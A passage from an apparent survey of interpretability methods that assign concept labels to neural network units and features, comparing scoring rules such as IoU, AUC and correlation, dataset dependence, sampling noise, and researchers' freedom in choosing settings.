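A score can also use the activations without dividing them into active and inactive. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, INVERT. It averages each image's activation map into one number, then computes the AUC, which is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every image with the concept activates the unit more than every image without it. INVERT searches for the concept, or the short formula of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not", with the highest AUC. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate labels, points out that INVERT requires labelled images but no hand-marked pixels.

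The AUC has a preference of its own, for narrow concepts. Bykov and colleagues took 50 random neurons from each of four networks trained on ImageNet and found that the best-scoring label was usually a single class, which covers only 0.1% of the images. To get broader labels they added a setting, alpha, for the smallest share of images a concept may cover. Raising it changed the label of neuron 88 in a ResNet18 as follows:

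| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport or motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Alpha therefore does much the same job as tau, but INVERT's user sets a minimum size directly, which at least makes the preference visible.

INVERT also includes a significance test, because the AUC is equivalent to a standard statistic for comparing two groups. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005 at every alpha shown. The test can reject a label that fits no better than chance, but it gives no basis for choosing between labels that pass.

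INVERT correctly named 73% to 87% of the output units of three ImageNet classifiers, where the correct labels are known, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. But this test favours INVERT, which prefers narrow concepts, because the correct label for an output unit is always one narrow class. That preference may do more harm in hidden layers, where a unit might respond to trucks in general.

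Correlation is a simpler score without a threshold. It measures how closely a unit's activations and the concept's values rise and fall together over all inputs, so weaker activations still affect the score, though less than stronger ones.

CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng that uses CLIP to match words with pictures, scores a word t by a form of mutual information:

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

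B is the set of images that most activate the unit, and p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that all of them show t. The second term penalises words that fit any set of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CLIP-Dissect estimates p(t) from the top images of the other units under study, so a unit's label can depend on which other units the researcher includes.

This score still has a threshold, which is the number of images it uses. The basic version used the top 28, which gave the best results on output units. The softer version, which Oikarinen and Weng preferred, uses the top 100 and gives each image a weight that falls from 0.998 for the first to 0.97 for the hundredth. An image that clearly lacks the concept multiplies the estimate of p(t | B) by one minus its weight, so by 0.002 if it ranks first and 0.03 if it ranks hundredth. An image ranked 101st has no effect.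 When Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the ranking for some of their most interpretable units, the labels fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images in the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the label.

### How well the scores work

Oikarinen and colleagues tested AUC, correlation and the mutual-information score with the same two checks that IoU passed, one making the correct concept too narrow and the other too broad. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both checks, on real units and on simulated perfect ones. They also measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect labels on units with a known function, using a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

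| Score | Real units whose score fell, concept too narrow | Real units whose score fell, concept too broad | Separating correct from incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Mutual information | 96% | 59% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Share of top examples with the concept | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Correlation was the best of all the scores. The mutual-information score passed with some settings and failed with others. INVERT's AUC failed because it often did not fall when the concept became too narrow.

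For example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show dogs and that a unit is active on exactly those 100. The AUC for "dog" is 1. For a name that covers only 50 of the dog pictures, chosen at random, the AUC is still 0.9975 (counting ties as half), because the other 50 are a small share of the 9,950 pictures the name doesn't cover. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.71 and the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

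These results might suggest always using correlation, but it does not solve the problem of base rates. Take the invented unit whose label changed from "dog" on Pascal to "chair" on ADE20k only because dogs are rarer there:

| Score | "dog", Pascal | "chair", Pascal | "dog", ADE20k | "chair", ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
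| AUC | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Correlation changes the label from "dog" to "chair", just as IoU does. Only the AUC, which failed the check, keeps "dog" on both datasets.

The two results have the same cause. For a unit that is either on or off, the AUC equals balanced accuracy, which hardly changes when dogs become rarer, so the label is stable. Randomly removing half the labels of a rare concept also hardly changes it, so a name that is too narrow scores almost as well as the right one. Researchers therefore have reason to choose a score based on whether they want labels that carry over between datasets or labels of the right breadth. Reporting both scores would take little extra work, since both can use the same activations and concept labels.

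Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. When concept and unit activity each occurred in more than 10% of inputs, every score except the share of top examples changed clearly when the concept was too broad. A score's reliability therefore depends partly on the probe dataset. Yan and colleagues add that the AUC needs more images to stabilize when a concept is rare.

### Open vocabularies

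CLIP-Dissect needs no concept annotations. Besides measuring how close its labels came to the true class names, Oikarinen and Weng gave it only the 1,000 ImageNet class names to choose from and measured what share of their ResNet-50's output units got exactly the right one:

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet | ImageNet and Broden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, top 100, weighted | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
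| Mutual information, top 28 | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Match between rankings | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |

The choice of images matters as much for methods that don't need annotations as it did for earlier ones. When the images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, more than half of the units got the wrong name, even with the best score and with the right name always on the list of candidates.

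Cosine similarity does very badly in CLIP-Dissect, but it was the second-best score, at 0.87, in the later comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the concept values that are compared with the unit's activations. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP's raw similarity values, whereas the later study used true labels or a model's estimates of whether a concept was present. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to a unit's average activation. A score that works well with one source of concept values may fail with another, so one can't choose the two separately.

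Unlike Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect can name things that the probe images do not show. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect used its images to find the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a unit for the little blue heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. But more than half of the dog and bird units got a wrong name, and a hidden unit has no class name to check the label against.

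The method also needs a cutoff to leave some units unlabelled. Oikarinen and Weng rated the labels for a sample of units by comparing each unit's label with the ten images that activated it most. They then chose the lowest cutoff at which the accepted labels had an average rating of 0.75 out of 1. With this cutoff, 70% of the neurons in one network and 78% in another counted as interpretable. The cutoff has a clearer justification than the 0.04 used in Network Dissection, but it is based only on the top images.

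MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) does not use a word list. People first described the top-activating images of many neurons, and a model learned to write similar descriptions. It then describes a new neuron from its 15 top-activating images. The descriptions can contain anything, but they depend on which networks supplied the training examples. Oikarinen and Weng compared versions of MILAN trained on different networks. The version trained only on ImageNet networks gave more wrong or overly general descriptions of units in a scene classifier, such as "vehicles" for a unit that detects buses.

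### Explaining the whole range of activations

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set out to explain weak activations as well as strong ones. To measure how much the top-activating images matter, they first set neurons in a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. The top 15 images, the number a method like MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect on average. The top 100, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. On average, each of the top 15 images matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but 15 are too few to represent what the neuron does overall.

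Their method, called Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum, for example

activation ≈ w₁ · P(dog) + w₂ · P(pet)

where P is the probability that the image shows the concept. The probabilities come from image labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method fits the weights to all activations, so it has no activation threshold, and it can give a neuron several concepts. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that used only the top images missed the dogs.

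To test an explanation, Oikarinen and Weng used it to predict the neuron's activations on new images and calculated the correlation with the real ones. They repeated this with three concept vocabularies:

| Concept vocabulary | Number of names | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Class names, Broden concepts and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 |
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.338 |

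The largest vocabulary did not do best. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that it contains more noise and lacks some precise names needed for ImageNet pictures.

Changing the vocabulary made little difference to the score. By comparison, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.187 on the same network and Network Dissection's scored 0.124. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP when writing the explanations lowered the score to 0.324, a bigger drop than either change of vocabulary caused. But the average score doesn't measure how many neurons got different words. "Sled" and "winter sports" might predict a neuron's activations about equally well, and a reader would take them for two different findings.

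The vocabulary also depends on the images. Before fitting, Oikarinen and Weng removed every name whose five best-matching images had an average SigLIP probability below 0.5. If the probe dataset had no sleds, this step would therefore remove "sled", even though nobody has to annotate sleds.

The number of concepts per neuron is another choice. The method allows at most ten and adds a concept only if it raises the correlation by at least 0.02, which gave an average of 4.7 concepts for this network. Whether a concept meets that minimum depends on how often it appears in the probe images. If very few images showed dogs, dog-like animals might improve the prediction too little to be included in the explanation, and the neuron would appear to detect only snow.

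Image generators can be used to test a label when the dataset has no pictures of the concept. *CoSy* does this by generating pictures of, say, sleds and checking whether they activate the unit more than ordinary pictures do. Oikarinen and colleagues object that some ordinary pictures may also contain sleds, and the test would wrongly count those pictures as lacking the concept. Such tests therefore tend to use scores that tolerate missing labels on pictures, but these scores also tolerate unit labels that are too narrow. The objection matters less if another model first checks the ordinary pictures for sleds.

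### Descriptions written by language models

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI extended automatic description to the neurons of language models. They showed GPT-4 the five text excerpts that most activated a neuron, taken from part of the model's training data, and asked what they had in common. GPT-4 then used this description to predict the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Researchers soon applied similar methods to sparse autoencoder features.

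A description can be any phrase, so labels are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. Researchers still have to choose a corpus and which excerpts to show the describing model. They can draw excerpts from several activation levels instead of only the highest, so that the model also gets excerpts that activate the neuron weakly.

Suppose that a neuron responds strongly to court rulings, moderately to referees' decisions and weakly to any other official decision. These are the descriptions a careful reader might write from two corpora:

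| Excerpts shown | News articles | Sports forum |
|---|---|---|
| Top only | court rulings | referees' decisions |
| Several activation levels | official decisions, especially by courts | official decisions, especially by referees |

Sampling from several activation levels makes the two descriptions more similar, but not identical. The sports forum contains no court rulings, so no way of sampling it can show that the neuron responds most to them.

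Sampling also affects how descriptions are tested. Language-model researchers have often scored them on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, because having a model judge a large random sample is expensive. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested a mixture of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. With ordinary random sampling, correlation fell for nearly all real units when the concept became too broad. With the mixture, it fell for only 60% of them, and correlation's score for separating correct from incorrect labels dropped from 0.88 to 0.66.

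The reason is that too few of the random inputs contain the concept. Suppose a good description fits 0.2% of all passages and a vaguer one fits those plus another 0.2%. If each test uses 25 random passages, about one test in 20 will include a passage that fits only the vaguer description. In the other 19, the two descriptions get the same score.

Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy against random text, which is good evidence that their descriptions fit the passages on which the neurons fire, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are specific enough. For example, the description "US states" would also score well for a neuron that fires on Colorado if few of the random passages mentioned a state. Passages about Utah and Nevada would be a better test.

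Work on images has the same weakness. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (Tang, Lagzian and colleagues, 2025) used multimodal models to describe sparse features and kept those whose descriptions were more than 80% accurate, which left 5,309 out of millions of candidates. People then looked at images that had activated a feature and agreed with its description 93% of the time. But they saw no images on which the feature was inactive, so a description could be far too general and still pass. One description is "Depiction of human figures and interactions in various settings", and the example picture that activated this feature also activated another with almost the same description. Both descriptions would fit a large share of photographs, including many on which the features may be inactive.

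### Two ways in which an autoencoder depends on data

With a sparse autoencoder, the training data can change which features it learns, and the texts or images chosen for labelling can change how each feature is described, as they can for any unit. Once training has finished, a feature computes the same function on every corpus, even if someone labelling it from news articles and someone labelling it from sports forums give it different names.

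The second stage is training the autoencoder. It learns a set of directions and rebuilds each activation by combining a few of them, so different training data can produce different directions. An autoencoder trained only on sports text would be unlikely to learn a feature for court rulings, but it might learn separate features for penalties and offside decisions. Its descriptions and those of an autoencoder trained on news would therefore apply to different units, and a difference between them would not show that either description was wrong.

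Tang and colleagues built a separate version of their system for chest X-rays. It has 899 patterns of its own, such as signs of a central venous catheter, and expert radiologists agreed with 74% of the descriptions they checked. The features, the images and the judges all changed in this version, so the lower agreement doesn't show that a feature's description gets worse when X-rays replace photographs.

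Two experiments would separate the effects. In the first, a researcher keeps one autoencoder fixed and tests each description on corpora that weren't used to write it. In the second, the researcher trains autoencoders on different corpora, runs them all on the same text, and checks which features of one closely match features of another. For the sports and news examples, the first experiment would show whether "referees' decisions" predicts the feature's activations on court reports, and the second would show whether the sports autoencoder has such a feature.

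## How much of the disagreement is sampling noise?

Sampling noise can change a unit's label, but it probably does not explain most of the disagreement between datasets. A probe dataset is a limited sample, so a label may depend on which horses or streets it happens to include. A larger sample from the same source reduces this noise. Switching to a different source, such as from ADE20k to Pascal, can also change the label because the new source has different kinds of pictures in different proportions. Collecting more pictures from both sources would make each label more certain for its own source, but it would not remove that difference.

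### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues use the mathematics of machine learning to analyse the noise in labels. Training a classifier means searching possible networks for one that matches a given human label, such as "dog". Labelling a unit reverses the search, since the researcher keeps the unit fixed and searches human concepts for the best match. Both searches select the best match on a limited sample, so both can overfit. With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, one may match best only because its pictures in this sample happened to fit the unit.

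The analysis distinguishes the measured similarity between a unit and a concept, which comes from the probe dataset, from the true similarity, which would come from unlimited inputs from the same source. The main theorem gives a margin r. With high probability, the measured and true similarity differ by no more than r for every concept on the list. For IoU, the margin is

r = √( ln(2N / δ) / (2n) )

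N is the number of concepts, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The effective sample size, n, is the number of inputs in the union, where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. Other inputs don't affect the IoU. The paper's summary of the formulas defines the terms of n as shares of the dataset, but its derivation uses counts. With shares, the margin would not shrink as the dataset grew.

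Network Dissection has 1,197 concepts. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the logarithm is 10.78. With 1,000 inputs in the union, the margin is √(10.78 / 2,000), or about 0.07. A margin of 0.01 needs about 54,000 inputs. The length of the concept list matters much less than the number of inputs:

| Concepts to choose from | Margin with 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
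| 1 | 0.043 | 18,400 |
| 1,197 | 0.073 | 53,900 |
| 20,000 | 0.082 | 68,000 |

A margin of 0.07 is nearly twice the IoU cutoff of 0.04, so a unit that barely passes could have a true IoU close to zero. The label is even less certain, because the winning concept's score may be too high and another concept's too low. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the chosen concept's true score is within 2r, or 0.15, of the highest true score. Most units that pass the cutoff score less than 0.15, so the guarantee is uninformative for them.

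An effective sample of 1,000 is not unusually small for Broden. Suppose that we count whole images and that a unit is active on 0.5% of Broden's 63,305 images, or 317 of them. The union is largest when none of these images contains the concept. Using the average number of images per concept that Bau and colleagues give for each category, the margins are at least as follows:

| Category | Images with an average concept | Largest possible union | Smallest possible margin |
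|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 38 | 355 | 0.12 |
| Texture | 140 | 457 | 0.11 |
| Object | 491 | 808 | 0.08 |
| Part | 854 | 1,171 | 0.07 |
| Material | 1,703 | 2,020 | 0.05 |
| Colour | 59,250 | 59,567 | 0.01 |

Only an average colour has a margin below the IoU cutoff.

Real errors are usually much smaller than the bound, which is a worst case. It allows for inputs that vary as much as fair coin tosses, and it adds up the error probabilities for all the concepts as if no two errors ever occurred together. For a true IoU of 0.05 and 1,000 inputs, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.028 instead of 0.073, even after allowing for 1,197 concepts, but that is still more than half of the IoU.

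Network Dissection adds up pixels rather than images, and one photograph of 250 by 250 pixels has 62,500 of them. But the theorem requires independent inputs, and the pixels within one image are not independent. If a unit is active on one part of a horse, it is more likely to be active on the part next to it, so a thousand pixels from one horse give little information about other horses. The bound is therefore far too optimistic when n is the number of pixels, though it is pessimistic when n is the number of images.

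The theorem also assumes that the probe dataset is a random sample from some source. Broden combines multiple collections, so it is unclear what a larger sample of the same kind would contain.

### Common and rare concepts

Yan and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data, for which they knew the true similarities. They simulated a unit that is active on 5% of inputs, together with one common concept and one rare one:

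| | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active, concept present | 3% | 0.09% |
| Unit active, concept absent | 2% | 4.91% |
| Unit inactive, concept present | 2% | 0.01% |
| Unit inactive, concept absent | 93% | 94.99% |
| True IoU | 0.43 | 0.018 |

They drew 1,000 random datasets of each size and recorded the error that 95% of the datasets stayed within. They compared five scores: IoU, AUC, accuracy (how often unit and concept agree), precision (how often the concept is present when the unit is active) and recall (how often the unit is active when the concept is present). Accuracy needed the least data for both concepts. For the common concept, AUC came next, and the other three did about equally well. For the rare concept, AUC and recall had much larger errors than IoU and precision. In a dataset of 10,000 inputs, only about ten contain the rare concept, and recall depends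 entirely on those ten, whereas IoU uses about 500 inputs.

A score with a small sampling error can still be bad at choosing labels. In this simulation, accuracy settles quickly as the sample grows, but it hardly distinguishes a good label from a useless one. The unit is active on nine tenths of the inputs that contain the rare concept, yet that concept's accuracy is 95.08%, barely above the 95% that a concept that never occurs would get.

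For the rare concept, IoU has a smaller absolute error than recall because the IoU itself is close to zero, but its error is larger relative to its value. Among 10,000 inputs, the unit and the concept coincide on about nine, give or take three, so the IoU is typically off by a third of its value, while recall is off by only about a tenth. Noise changes a label only when the errors are large enough to reverse the order of two concepts.

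A second simulation comes closer to testing this. It gave each unit 1,000 candidate concepts, with frequencies from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and measured how far the chosen concept's true score fell below the best concept's. This loss was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset size, as the theory predicts, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The simulated inputs were independent, so the result does not show how many real photographs a researcher needs.

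Yan and colleagues labelled units of a ResNet-50 with CLIP-Dissect, varying the number of real images from 100 to 50,000. Depending on the number of images, one unit was labelled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and another's labels included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". The researchers judge that the labels became more accurate with more images, but they show only a few examples.

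### Repeating the labelling on resampled images

Researchers can estimate the noise in a real label without a formula by using the bootstrap, a standard resampling technique. They draw images at random from the probe dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some images then appear several times, and about 37% of the originals do not appear at all. Yan and colleagues did this 100 times, relabelled every unit each time, and counted how often each label came up.

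Each unit gets a set of labels instead of a single one. The procedure adds labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If 70 runs gave "horse", 20 "cow", 6 "sheep" and 4 something else, the set would be horse, cow and sheep. The network processes each image only once, so the 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect in one test.

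Network Dissection was steadier than CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50, the network in the main experiment. In that experiment, CLIP-Dissect also chose abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". For a fairer comparison, the appendix gives both methods Broden's images and concepts. It also reports averages for two newer networks, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a ConvNeXt:

| Network | Runs with the most frequent label, Network Dissection | Runs with the most frequent label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect |
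|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

On the ConvNeXt, the order reverses, and Network Dissection's most frequent label appears in little more than a quarter of runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is steadier because it uses the location of activity within the image, but it uses location on the ConvNeXt too, so this cannot be the full explanation. The noise in a label evidently depends on the network as well as the method, so a result for one network may not hold for another.

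A method that called every unit "brown" would give the same label in all 100 runs, so a steady label is not necessarily a good one. The count also treats a change from "car" to "bus" the same as a change from "car" to "horse", so a vocabulary with many near-synonyms makes a method look less steady.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The theorem assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds that of every other concept by at least some lead Δ. For IoU, the chance that a single run picks the wrong concept is then at most

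p = 2N e^(−nΔ²/2)

For 1,197 concepts and a lead of 0.02, this expression is larger than 1 when the union has 1,000 inputs, so it gives no guarantee. It falls to about 0.05 when the union has 54,000 inputs.

Both assumptions fail for some units. ADE20k has no label for the shop windows that one unit seemed to detect, and another unit's scores for "bed" and "curtain" differed by only 0.005. All 100 runs also reuse the images of one dataset, although the proof treats them as independent attempts that each fail with probability p. If the horses in that dataset happen to be unusual, most runs will go wrong in the same way, and the real probability of including the right label can be lower than the one given in the theorem.

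### Adding noise to the pixels

Labels can also change when the sample of images stays the same but the pixels change slightly. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the probe images and labelled the units again. They tested Network Dissection's labels and MILAN's written descriptions on a VGG16 trained to recognise scenes. These are the results for its last convolutional layer, called conv5_3, with noise on every image:

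| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection labels that changed | MILAN descriptions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.04 | 13.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.02 typically shifts a pixel by about 5 of the 255 usual brightness steps. According to the paper's abstract, such noise changes the concepts assigned to up to 28% of neurons. That figure is for MILAN, and the figure for Network Dissection is about 6%.

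The two rates use different definitions of a change. A Network Dissection label counts as changed whenever the word is different, while a MILAN description counts as changed only if an automatic similarity score between the old and new wording is 0.642 or lower. Srivastava and colleagues chose that threshold by judging 500 pairs of descriptions themselves, so that equally many pairs were wrongly classified as changed and as unchanged. The methods also used different images. Still, MILAN's higher rate makes sense, because it relies on a few top images, and a slight change in activations can replace some of them. Network Dissection uses half a percent of all positions, so a few replacements matter less.

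Labels in deeper layers were more sensitive to noise. At a noise strength of 0.02, none of the Network Dissection labels changed in conv3_3, a middle layer, and about 1% changed in conv4_3. The kind of noise also mattered. At the same strength, Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed 12.5% of the labels in conv5_3.

This test shows how easily a small disturbance can reverse the order of the leading concepts, but it does not estimate sampling noise because it adds and removes no images. Some of the label changes may be correct, since a unit may respond differently to grainy images. Srivastava and colleagues also found that deliberate, imperceptible changes to the probe images can alter far more labels than random noise does.

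### Why resampling cannot reveal dependence on the source

On their project page, Yan and colleagues describe stability as whether a different dataset would give the same concept. Their procedure tests something narrower, because every resample is drawn from the same dataset. In 95% of Pascal's resamples, between 11.4% and 12.6% of the images will contain a dog, and the share will practically never come near ADE20k's 0.5%. Likewise, if every plane in a dataset is in the air, a unit that detects planes only against the sky could get the label "airplane" in all 100 runs.

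Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured both sampling noise and the effect of dataset choice in a language model that writes code. For each of 188 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, Wilam generated prompts in which the surrounding code followed stated proportions, and measured how strongly every neuron responded to the element. A second draw of prompts with the same proportions gave nearly the same pattern of responses, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986. Changing the proportions moved the pattern a median of 2.34 times as far as a new draw did, and moved it further than a new draw for 184 of the 188 elements.

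The ratio of 2.34 is only a rough guide to how much the source matters. Wilam used the same basic examples of each element in both draws and varied only their surroundings, so the study underestimates the noise. But all the prompts came from one generator, and real code from another source could differ more. Wilam also started from a concept and looked for neurons that respond to it, whereas labelling goes from neuron to concept.

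In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched three language models for circuits, the sets of connections that a model uses for a particular task, and measured the overlap between results in the same way as IoU. Circuits from 100 resamples of one dataset had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. On these averages, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, but the paraphrasing tests left out one of the three tasks, so the averages do not cover the same cases.

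Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that sampling noise was easier to reduce than the effect of prompt wording. With a better way of scoring connections, circuits from separate samples overlapped at least as much as before. But when they worded one grammar task in different ways, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups with almost no overlap. More prompts of either kind would not bring the two groups together. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between repeated runs of a method that randomly deletes parts of the data, but the runs differ only in their random deletions, so this figure does not measure the effect of changing the data source.

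For unit labels, the best available comparison is between the bootstrap and the switch from ADE20k to Pascal. In the bootstrap of Network Dissection on the ResNet-50, a unit's most frequent label came up in 79.2% of runs on average, so two runs will agree on at least 0.792², or 63%, of the units and disagree on at most 37%. When Ramaswamy and colleagues switched datasets, 80% of the units they compared got a different label and 56% got an unrelated one. The choice of dataset therefore seems to matter more than sampling noise, but the bootstrap and the switch used different networks, and ADE20k and Pascal are each much smaller than Broden, so labels based on them are noisier.

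Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report relabelling the units with a second sample from either dataset. One could split ADE20k at random into two halves of about 9,870 images, nearly as many as Pascal's 10,103, and label every unit with each half and with Pascal. The disagreement between the two halves would measure the sampling noise, and any further disagreement between a half and Pascal would come from the difference between the datasets.

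## Are these choices hidden researcher freedom, and what should be reported?

Researchers have a lot of freedom in how they label units, but little of it is hidden in the best-known work. Network Dissection reports its settings and shows what happens when one of them changes. A more common fault than hiding a setting is stating it without testing whether the labels depend on it, so readers don't know which labels would stay the same under another reasonable choice.

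### Researcher degrees of freedom in psychology

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting and which observations to drop. Each option may be reasonable, but problems arise when researchers try several and report only the one that gives a statistically significant result, usually one that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

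To measure the damage, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments in which there was nothing to find:

| What the researcher could choose | Experiments with a significant result |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes, or their average, to report | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten observations per group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to control for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
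| All of these | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment with an impossible result. Students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who had heard another song (p = 0.040). Every statement in the short write-up was true, but only the full write-up mentions that there was a third song, that the students answered about a dozen other questions, and that the team checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It also reports that the difference was not significant without a correction for the age of each student's father (p = 0.33).

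A researcher can have this problem even after running only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) point out that people often run a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. Each choice seems natural at the time, so the researcher honestly denies having searched for a result. Gelman and Loken regret terms such as "fishing", and even "researcher degrees of freedom", because these terms sound like accusations of cheating.

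Someone labelling a unit could easily do the same. Suppose a researcher glances at a unit's top images, sees some animals, and sensibly chooses a probe dataset with plenty of animals. If the top images had shown furniture, the researcher would have chosen photographs of rooms. The researcher runs only one analysis, but the resulting label, "horse", depends partly on that first glance.

### Sixty analyses of one unit

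Here are some defensible settings for labelling one unit of a scene classifier:

- five activation thresholds: a tau of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04
- four probe datasets: Broden, ADE20k, Pascal, or held-out images that a segmentation model has annotated
- three scores: IoU, balanced accuracy, or the correlation between activation mask and concept.

They combine into 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 analyses. A second concept vocabulary would double that to 120. For a layer of 512 units, the 60 analyses produce 30,720 labels, and a paper might print ten of them.

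Many of the 60 labels for a unit will agree, but even a few effectively independent analyses let a researcher select a favourable result. Suppose that none of the 512 units has anything to do with horses, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being labelled "horse" in any one analysis. A single analysis has a 40% chance of producing at least one "horse detector". If the 60 analyses overlap so much that they are equivalent to only five independent ones, the chance that at least one of them produces a "horse detector" is 92%.

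The comparison with psychology is limited because the IoU cutoff of 0.04, unlike a significance test, has no stated error rate. Simmons and colleagues could show how far the real error rate of a significance test exceeded the stated one, but nobody can say how much a free choice of settings inflates the error rate of the IoU cutoff.

### The charge and the reply

Unit labelling arguably has this problem. Researchers mostly choose probe datasets because they come with annotations, as Ramaswamy and colleagues observed. Researchers also take the tau of 0.005 from earlier papers and usually print only one label per unit. Zhou and colleagues, for example, note that a unit may detect several concepts but keep only the top-ranked one.

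However, Zhou and colleagues disclosed these choices. They state the threshold and the cutoff, explain why they prefer a tight threshold, publish a sweep of tau, and warn that results depend on the vocabulary. They also list possible biases. For example, Broden has no name for the corner of a room, and a unit that detects only the legs of wooden stools would score poorly for "chair" and might not count as a detector.

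A shared default also gives researchers less room to choose settings for the results they produce. Someone who uses Broden, IoU and a tau of 0.005 because everyone else does runs only one of the 60 analyses, which in Gelman and Loken's terms is close to a test fixed in advance. The choice depended on the results mainly for the method's inventors, who preferred 0.005 partly because of the labels it produced. The shortage of annotated datasets has a similar effect, because researchers have few to choose from.

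But a default can still produce wrong labels. If a tau of 0.005 hides a unit's response to brown things, it hides that response in every paper that uses the same threshold, so agreement between those papers does not independently confirm the label.

The word "hidden" therefore fits only some of the choices, and the remedy depends on what is wrong:

| The choice is | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
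| undisclosed | the activation value T on each dataset, which Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report | publish it |
| disclosed but untested | Broden as the only probe dataset | repeat the labelling on another dataset |
| arbitrary but fixed | a tau of 0.005 for every network | sweep it before making claims about a single unit |

One choice can have more than one of these faults. The tau of 0.005 is disclosed and fixed, but the published sweep covers only one layer of one AlexNet, so the value is untested on other networks.

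Undisclosed choices are the most serious because readers can rarely detect them from the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied this problem in counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for a model's output to change. Quality scores often varied more between random seeds than between cherry-picked and ordinary explanations, and cherry-picking could improve the scores. The paper concludes that reducing hidden freedom is better than looking for signs of it afterwards. This probably holds for unit labels too, since an IoU of 0.22 looks the same whether it came from the only analysis run or the best of 60.

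### What papers disclose

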